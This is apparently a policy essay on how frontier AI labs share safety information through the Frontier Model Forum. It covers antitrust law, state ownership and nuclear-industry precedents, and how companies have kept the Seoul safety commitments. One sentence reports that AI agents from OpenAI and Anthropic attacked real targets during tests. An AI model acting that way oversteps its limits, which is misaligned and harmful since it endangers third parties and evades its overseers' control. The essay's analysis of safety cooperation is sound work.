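The members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings about attacks on their models because each company expects to gain from it. Any of them can stop, and nobody can order them to tell each other anything. The US government, by contrast, can order Los Alamos and Livermore to examine each other's warheads.

### Six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on July 26, 2023 (Axios, *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers*). Amazon and Meta have since joined. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

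The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, but it does no lobbying. Its members fund it through fees. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of representatives from the member companies.

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, it must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must prove that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release and that it supports outside evaluations. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year, so a company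 can qualify without having the best current model.

### The March 2025 agreement

The founders wanted a secure way to share safety information, but they had no signed agreement until March 2025, when all the members joined one. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what it should cover. Before that, the Forum had tried smaller steps, such as alerting researchers at other members when Anthropic published new jailbreaks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and open only to members.

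The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting without human control.

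The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows a company that receives such information to use it for only nine purposes. These include strengthening its safeguards, designing safety tests, looking for the same flaw in its own systems, and generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. None of the nine allows a company to use a competitor's information to build a more capable product. That limit may be hard to enforce, because a model retrained to close a safety gap may also sell better.

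In February 2026 the Forum said its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* set out plans to let outside companies take part, starting with other frontier developers, and to open further channels to governments where needed. In May the Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, and said it was still working on the expansion. In June, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that all six members had signed the agreement, and mentioned no other signatories.

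Outsiders can't check these claims. The text of the agreement is not public, and neither update gives the number of warnings exchanged, an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result, or any indication of which companies contribute most. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but it is less clear why it could not publish the rules of the exchange or a yearly count of warnings. For now, a member could stop contributing without outsiders noticing.

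The Forum's public work is easier to judge. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, similar to the scores that security teams already use for software flaws. The system's criteria resemble those of the scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the suspension of Fable 5.

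### Sharing information about Chinese copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum for a more commercial purpose. According to people familiar with the matter, they were sharing information through it to detect distillation by Chinese competitors that breached their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One anonymous source said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

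Meserole told Congress that a distilled model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and that if its developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. The danger is real, but the companies also have a commercial interest in stopping cheap imitations. All three stand to lose customers to the same outsiders, which probably makes this information easier to share than information about embarrassing flaws in their own products.

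Information about distillation may carry the most legal risk to share, because sharing it means established companies are cooperating against cheaper competitors. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The government and private parties can both sue, and private parties may win triple damages.

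Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most safety cooperation would survive a lawsuit. Companies run little risk by exchanging jailbreaks, as long as they don't discuss prices, customers or release dates. But even a company that expects to win may share less than the law allows, to avoid the cost and publicity of being sued.

An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses without any understanding with its competitors has made no agreement that could be challenged. Under its membership rules, the Forum asks companies only for this kind of internal mechanism for pausing. If several companies sign a contract to pause together, a court might treat it as a joint cut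 in output and condemn it automatically. They could instead each hire the same outside auditor and promise to stop whenever any company's model fails. That would have much the same effect, although the auditor's independence might help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Companies that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead suggests that Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. He suggests that Congress could also copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempted exchanges of threat information from antitrust claims. The Law Reform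 Institute has drafted such an exemption for frontier AI risks, and Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) also argued for a bill to protect cooperation on AI security.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety research. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies asked for public comments in February 2026 but had not replaced the guidelines by July. A lab can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department may decline to answer, and a favourable reply wouldn't bind it later or stop a private lawsuit.

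The issue became more urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow "certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds similar views among former officials and suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing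 cyber threats as a possible model for exchanging information about AI vulnerabilities. The statement would be much less useful to companies that wanted to coordinate their pace of development.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a complaint, filed by September 21, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Three of them belong to the Forum. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than sharing information about threats, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about any meeting with a competitor.

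Some of that caution is justified. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed to do no more than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could likewise use safety meetings to agree on a low standard that none of them would exceed.

### Other bodies

On August 4, 2026, more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a different kind of exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently attacked real targets during tests. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, is also promoting the plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which participants would confidentially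 report security incidents and near misses, warn anyone affected, and work out together what had gone wrong. SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control its findings.

SAFE could reach many companies that use AI agents but will never qualify for the Forum. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails doesn't make the news. But 120 organisations will find it harder than six to keep shared information secret, and the Forum warned in May that loosely defined sharing can overwhelm participants with low-value reports. SAFE was still a proposal in August, and its sponsors were inviting others to help write the rules.

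Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

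### Could a state-owned lab stay a member?

The Forum's published membership criteria don't mention ownership. If the US government bought OpenAI and kept it as a company with published safety guidelines, OpenAI could probably remain a member. Industry bodies for nuclear operators already include state-owned companies. A secret government project would find it harder to qualify, since it would have to show the Forum evidence of its safety reviews and accept outside evaluations. The criteria also refer throughout to "member firms", and a government department isn't a firm, though the board could change the criteria.

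Meserole calls the information-sharing agreement a "side agreement", which suggests that a company could belong to the Forum without taking part in the exchange. The other members might choose this arrangement for a state-owned lab. It could attend workshops and help with public guidance, while the other five shared jailbreaks only with each other.

A passive minority stake would change little on the board, because the company would still choose its own representative. Under full ownership, that representative would answer to the government that regulates the other five companies and buys from them. Those companies might hesitate to criticise a government proposal in front of that representative. If several members became state-owned, their representatives could vote together on the budget or on admitting new members, including foreign ones.

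### Antitrust and public records

State ownership would protect some members from antitrust claims and leave others exposed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that nobody can sue the US Postal Service under the antitrust laws, because it is part of the federal government. A lab run as a federal agency could expect the same treatment, but a private company that agreed with that lab to slow down might not share that immunity. A 5% public stake would not protect a company.

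The government can help more by giving orders or approving agreements. A legal order to pause would remove the antitrust risk for every company it covered, regardless of who owned it. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also allows the President to approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions these agreements as a subject for later work. They could let the Forum's members discuss more than they dare to now, with the state sponsoring the agreements rather than owning the companies.

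State control of a laboratory could expose the safety information it receives to public-records requests. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and to corporations that the government controls, though probably not to companies in which it holds a small stake. If Anthropic sent a list of working jailbreaks to a state-owned OpenAI, a journalist or a competitor could request it. Officials could probably refuse under the Act's exemptions for trade secrets and classified material, but Anthropic would depend on those officials, and perhaps on a judge, to keep the list secret. Meserole has already asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to agencies may become public.

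### Classified members

A lab that did classified work could receive warnings from the other members and be unable to send any back. The Forum describes information sharing as an arrangement in which every member contributes and benefits. Companies that kept sharing and got nothing in return would have little reason to continue, even if they understood that secrecy was the reason. Many safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, also could not see classified American findings because of their nationality.

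The state might also want to leave a flaw unfixed. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a Chinese model, and an intelligence agency could prefer to exploit it secretly. The Forum's rules limit members to safety and security purposes, but a government may understand "security" to include spying. A private company that suspects another of misusing its information can at least threaten to sue or leave, but it would struggle to find out what a classified laboratory had done with that information.

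### Would the others keep talking?

In its May brief, the Forum wrote that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A state-owned member would make other members fear a penalty. Suppose Microsoft found a serious flaw in one of its models and told the Forum. If a government lab were a member, Microsoft might have told the government before it had a fix, and officials might ask why it hadn't filed a formal report. The Forum advises against designing exchanges that trigger reporting duties, because companies will then share less.

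However, private members already have reason to fear this. In June 2026, a finding by researchers at Amazon, a fellow member of the Forum, led to the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Nothing public suggests that the finding went through the Forum. Many developers also brief the government voluntarily, and Anthropic has promised to notify agencies of serious jailbreaks. A state-owned member would therefore learn some things the government hears anyway, but earlier and in a rougher form. The Forum is meant to carry early, rough information, so the loss could still be considerable.

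The members could try to limit the damage by contract. A state-owned lab might promise that only its safety staff would see shared information and that they would not pass it to regulators. The promise would be more convincing if a statute backed it, since without one a later administration could order the staff to hand everything over.

Private companies might fear competitive disadvantage less if the government lab sold nothing. It would not compete for their customers, so a company could tell it about a weakness more comfortably than it could tell Google. If the lab kept selling its models with public funding, the other labs would probably trust it even less than they trust each other now.

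### If one owner held them all

Shared ownership removes rivalry only when it is extensive. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, as aicentral notes, yet all four companies still compete. Small government stakes in every Forum member would probably leave that competition largely unchanged.

If the state fully owned all six labs, it would lose nothing when one lab learned from another, so the labs would no longer need nine permitted uses to protect trade secrets. Most of the antitrust problem would also disappear, because American courts generally treat subsidiaries wholly owned by one parent as a single enterprise, which can't conspire with itself. Managers could order a lab to report every jailbreak it found, whereas the Forum can only ask. Work against distillation might improve most, because intelligence agencies could share what they knew about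 the people behind it. The labs might still hide flaws from each other if they had to compete for budgets, as the weapons laboratories did over the replacement warhead.

This is also the least likely case, because four of the members, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have AI labs that are parts of much larger businesses. A government could take over OpenAI and Anthropic far more easily than it could separate Google DeepMind from Google. If it took over only those two, the Forum would have two state-owned members and four private ones. The state-owned members could share everything with each other. The private members would have to decide how much to tell them.

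Even if the government acquired all six labs, it would have little use for the Forum's plan to include other companies. Today, a private American lab that found a dangerous jailbreak could warn Cohere in Canada, subject to export controls, but a merged government project might need an official's permission to give the same warning.

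## Nuclear operators: an industry body with state-owned members

Private and state-owned nuclear operators have shared safety information through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) since 1989. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant is a member, and governments own many of these companies. Engineers from one operator inspect another's plants, even when their governments are rivals. State ownership therefore doesn't have to end an industry's cooperation on safety, but frontier labs lack some of the conditions that have kept nuclear operators cooperating.

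### The American institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its chairman, William Lee, told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the industry had equated safety with obeying regulations and had learned that this was wrong (transcript in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). The presidential inquiry into the accident had similarly concluded that the industry must also set and police its own standards, as quoted in Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*.

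INPO had publicly owned members from the start. Lee said he had never seen such enthusiastic cooperation among investor-owned, publicly owned and cooperatively owned utilities. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that runs reactors, is a member like any other. The NRC regulates it as it does other operators, so the government owns the reactors through one body and regulates them through another.

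INPO's teams visit each plant and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though at the time of the report it had never needed to. A suspended company would struggle to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's reports. INPO's rating of each plant also directly affects its premiums, according to *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

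The insurance link was part of the plan from the beginning. Mattson (1979), an NRC official, reported in August that the utilities were exploring a mutual insurance scheme and would probably require INPO membership to join it. Devanney, an opinion blogger, credits INPO's creation to a law that makes American operators share the cost of each other's accidents. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable hold over its members.

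INPO also had to decide what its reviewers should tell the government, a question the Forum would face if it admitted a state-owned lab. If reviewers find a defect that the law requires a plant to report, they first tell the plant's managers, who are expected to report it themselves. If the managers don't, INPO must make sure the NRC hears of it. INPO otherwise keeps its findings on each plant confidential, though it encourages plants to show them to NRC inspectors on site.

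### Operators from East and West

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 harmed nuclear companies that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) recalls in *Safety is everyone's business* that the accident ended any illusion that operators could work only within their own companies or countries. Operators held WANO's first meeting in Moscow on May 15, 1989. The Soviet state owned its plants, the French state owned the utility EDF, and WANO's first chairman, Lord Marshall, had run Britain's state-owned electricity generator. WANO therefore included state companies from the start and never had to decide later whether to admit them.

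One of its first aims was for staff from every Soviet plant to visit a Western one, and for Western staff to visit every Soviet plant. The World Nuclear Association says the operators managed this within two years. An international team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary. By the end of 2009, every commercial nuclear plant in the world had hosted at least one review.

WANO works mainly through four regional centres, in Moscow, Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo. It has its head office in London and a support office in Shanghai. Each regional centre has three seats on the governing board. Companies join a centre according to location or expertise, so membership doesn't always follow political blocs. China's operators are spread across three centres, and the operator that runs Russian-designed reactors at Tianwan belongs to the Moscow centre.

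In a peer review, a team of mostly engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant. They read its documents, watch its crews and walk around the site, then write a confidential report on its strengths and the areas it should improve. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, WANO's chief executive said confidentiality allowed reviewers to be "far more aggressive and forthright". He contrasted this with the safety missions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, which has to publish its findings.

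Members also report accidents and near misses. An operator sends a report to its regional centre, which checks that it is clear and complete and forwards it to every member. If other plants need to act at once, the operator sends a first notice before it knows the cause, then a full analysis later. When WANO sees a worrying pattern, it can issue a special report with recommendations. It issued such a report six days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had sent a detailed response.

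WANO has weaker sanctions than INPO. It can send reviewers back, write a special report and finally confront the company's board, but it can't fine a company or close a plant. The World Nuclear Association attributes the difference to INPO working within one country, with one regulator and one legal system. State ownership probably weakens these sanctions further, since a government may have appointed the board that WANO confronts. A government can also pay for its own losses, so it has less to fear from an insurer.

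### The same reviews for state companies

The French state now owns all of EDF. Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear plants, belongs to the state corporation Rosatom. China National Nuclear Power and China General Nuclear are state-controlled, and South Korea's operator belongs to a utility in which the state holds a majority. According to the IAEA, every organisation that operates a nuclear power plant is a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), so all of these operators are members. The IAEA also notes that WANO has no direct association with governments.

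WANO's *Paris Centre* lists both private members, such as Spain's Iberdrola, and state-owned ones, such as EDF, China General Nuclear and Ukraine's Energoatom. WANO reviews every member every four years, whoever owns it. Managers from the state companies EDF, Rosenergoatom and China National Nuclear Power sit on its governing board.

Some operators have changed owners while they were WANO members. The Japanese government took control of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, and France bought out EDF's last private shareholders in 2023. Neither company had to leave, because membership depends on operating reactors. These are the closest nuclear precedents for a frontier lab staying in the Forum after a government takes it over.

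### Evidence of success and failure

INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. These are big improvements, but INPO was describing its own success. It's also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to peer review, because regulators became stricter after Three Mile Island and utilities could earn more by running their plants without interruption.

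Reviewers also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant. WANO later sent a special report on the case to operators around the world so they could learn from it.

TEPCO was a private company when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima plant and three reactors melted down, so state ownership wasn't to blame. The accident exposed a broader weakness in WANO's reviews, which had concentrated on how staff operated a plant and left out its design and location. Reviewers could judge whether a crew was well trained without asking whether the plant could withstand a very large wave. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted that it had revealed "gaps".

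A commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries proposed reforms, and WANO's members approved them unanimously in Shenzhen in October 2011. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* quotes a WANO leader's warning that the hard work was still to come. WANO had aimed to review each plant at least every six years and now does so every four, with a follow-up visit after two. Reviewers now also examine plans for severe accidents and the storage of spent fuel, give each plant a confidential score, and review each company's headquarters every six years (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). WANO checks whether a plant properly manages the design features that keep its reactor safe, but it still doesn't evaluate the design or recommend changes to it.

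The members paid for the extra work. The Paris Centre grew from 40 employees in 2010 to 157 in December 2025. The reforms' effect on the likelihood of a major accident is harder to judge, because such accidents were already rare.

### The Moscow Centre since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought Rosatom, a WANO member, into conflict with another member. Rosatom runs Russia's nuclear weapons complex as well as its nuclear power plants. The British defence institute RUSI writes in *Mess Around and Find Out* that the company contributed to the occupation of Chernobyl and of Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant. Bellona, an environmental organisation, says Rosatom has become a militarized part of the Russian state.

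On March 31, 2022, WANO's board moved Energoatom from the Moscow Centre to the Paris Centre at the company's request, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The war was not the only reason, as the two centres had already agreed that Paris would take over Energoatom's reviews that year (World Nuclear News, *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*). The transfer included Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had already seized. Chernobyl's operator moved to the Paris Centre in July.

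WANO kept its Russian members. In 2026 Moscow was still a full regional centre, and the head of Rosenergoatom sat on the global board. The centre still conducts reviews, some with Western experts. In November 2026, 17 experts from Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, China, Slovakia and the United States finished reviewing Akkuyu, a plant Rosatom is building in Turkey, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Эксперты определили пять сильных сторон АЭС "Аккую"* (2026). Yeni Akit's *Akkuyu'da devreye alma öncesi kritik inceleme tamamlandı* reports that some of the experts came from WANO's Paris and Atlanta centres.

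The operator announced that the team had found five strengths at Akkuyu. It mentioned no weaknesses, although WANO's reviews are supposed to identify those too. Confidentiality helps reviewers be frank, but it also lets a company publish only the praise. Praise from foreign experts is useful to Rosatom, which sells reactors abroad.

Other contacts may have narrowed. Mail.ru's *На площадке Нововоронежской АЭС атомщики обменялись лучшими производственными практиками* describes a Moscow Centre workshop on maintenance records with participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, and none from Western Europe or North America. This is weak evidence, because it is only one workshop and most of the Moscow Centre's members are outside the West.

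The case for expelling Rosenergoatom is that membership gives Rosatom respectability while Rosatom helps to occupy another member's plant. RUSI makes a similar complaint about the IAEA in *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, noting that a former Rosenergoatom manager still heads the agency's nuclear energy department. But expulsion would end WANO's reviews of Russian reactors, and an accident at one of them could contaminate other countries. WANO cannot make an army leave a plant, and it has kept its reviews going by limiting itself to the safe operation of plants.

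### Would this work for frontier AI?

WANO's members cooperate partly because they all lose when any plant fails, a point WANO (2026) repeated on the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl. After Fukushima, for example, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors, although none had failed. A catastrophe caused by one company's AI model would probably also bring restrictions on the others. But competitors can gain from smaller failures. While export controls kept Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, OpenAI could keep selling its models to the same customers.

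Nuclear operators have less to gain from each other's troubles, because a power plant in Korea can't take customers from one in France. When American utilities began to compete in some areas after deregulation, INPO's members kept sharing safety information but left out cost and sales data.

Nuclear operators also lose little by revealing what WANO asks about. At Akkuyu, the reviewers praised how the plant trains engineers, protects against wildfires and produces purified water. A competitor could copy all of these without doing Rosatom much harm. AI companies consider far more of their work sensitive. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October report.

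The biggest difference is that governments can keep civilian reactors apart from military ones. Rosatom makes nuclear weapons, but a Slovak engineer who watches a crew train at Akkuyu learns nothing about warheads. Navies also run reactors, but keep them outside the industry's system. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine and brought the US Navy's high standards to the power companies, but INPO did not review the Navy's own reactors.

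The same frontier model can be both a civilian product and a military asset. For example, a safety test of how well the system behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exploits software flaws also measures how useful it would be in a cyberattack. If a state relied on such a model for spying or defence, a list of the model's weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy. Rosatom can admit an American reviewer to Akkuyu without exposing its weapons work, but the US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese engineer test a model that its military used.

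The kind of state control therefore matters more than ownership. A publicly owned lab that sold ordinary commercial products could join an industry body, as EDF and the Tennessee Valley Authority have, if a separate agency regulated it. A lab that worked mainly under classified contracts would be more like a naval reactor programme and would probably not join.

Labs with military customers could still compare some safety practices if they copied WANO's narrow approach. They could discuss how they contain AI agents during tests, who has the authority to stop a training run, and how staff report near misses, all without showing each other a model. The reviews would have to be much more frequent than WANO's, since a lab may release several generations of models in four years. The reviews would also have the weakness that Fukushima exposed, because WANO's reviewers watched the operators and left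 the plant's design to others. An AI body that reviewed only a lab's procedures would miss the models, which are the most dangerous part.

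## The Seoul commitments and how companies have kept them

Each organisation that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. This is looser than the practice of nuclear operators, who let engineers from other companies inspect their plants. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published such rules. Several of the best-known labs have since weakened theirs, although no government had taken over the labs.

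### What the companies promised

The UK government announced the commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. The companies agreed to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it with outsiders, including governments. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

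Most of the substantive commitments are under the first outcome. A company must assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It must also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

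Under the second outcome, companies assign people and resources to this work. Under the third, they report publicly on how they are carrying it out and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered.

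Under the commitments, companies should also seek their home governments' advice on thresholds, where appropriate, and set thresholds that fit any international agreements those governments have joined. All of this assumes that a company and its home government are separate. If the government owned the company, confidential disclosure to the government would just be a report to the owner. The commitments don't cover government ownership or whether the promises would still apply under it.

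The commitments also leave a lot to the company, which chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Its approach "may evolve", provided the company publishes the changes and its reasons. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a developer that has fallen behind can argue that it has very few obligations under them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of several systems of AI governance, criticizes voluntary commitments because the labs define the risks, select the tests, and never have to justify their decisions to any outside body.

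### Who signed and who published

Sixteen organisations signed the commitments in Seoul. The chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the French summit (MLex (2025)). China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework. Most of the others waited for the deadline. Soon after it passed, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed eleven of the twenty signatories with a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. Nvidia's followed within weeks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the total at twelve in March. The total was still twelve in December 2025, when METR's list looked like this:

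| Signatories | Framework published | No framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| North American and European companies (13) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI |
| South Korean companies (2) | Naver | Samsung |
| Abu Dhabi organisations (2) | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Chinese companies (3) | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

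Either six or eight companies broke their promise, depending on how one treats IBM and Samsung. IBM has published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) includes both companies in its count of eight.

Some of the others may have had little to report, such as Inflection, most of whose staff Microsoft had hired two months before the Seoul summit. This is less likely to be true of Mistral and Zhipu, which were still releasing large models. Neither had published a framework by June 3, 2026, sixteen months after the summit in France, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give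 a framework to the EU's AI Office. European regulators may therefore see a framework from Mistral before the public does.

### How good the frameworks are

METR lists the companies' frameworks but doesn't grade them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best feature of every competitor's framework would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the low scores.

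All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This undermines the strongest promise made in Seoul, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold that nobody can measure. Most companies also reserved the right to decide later, writing that they "may consider" a pause rather than committing to one. None had a proper process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list.

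The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and industries with decades of accidents to learn from have had much longer to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a short document.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on a broader range of evidence. The grades for safety frameworks were B− for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C− for Meta and D for xAI. Both assessments ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they differ on Meta. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen.

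### Disputed cases

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Its framework had promised to share such results. The company published a card in August, along with the final version of the framework, which had been a draft since February. The final version no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI had also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, and now said only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. xAI could argue that a draft binds nobody. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, and the Seoul commitments require companies to give reasons when they change their approach.

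Google DeepMind's case is more debatable. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's safety results only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI institute, had examined the model. The Seoul text supports both sides to some extent. It commits companies to assessing a model before deploying it and to being open about their work, but it sets no date for publishing the results and names nobody to settle such a dispute.

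### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. Without them, it would have had to stop even if its competitors carried on.

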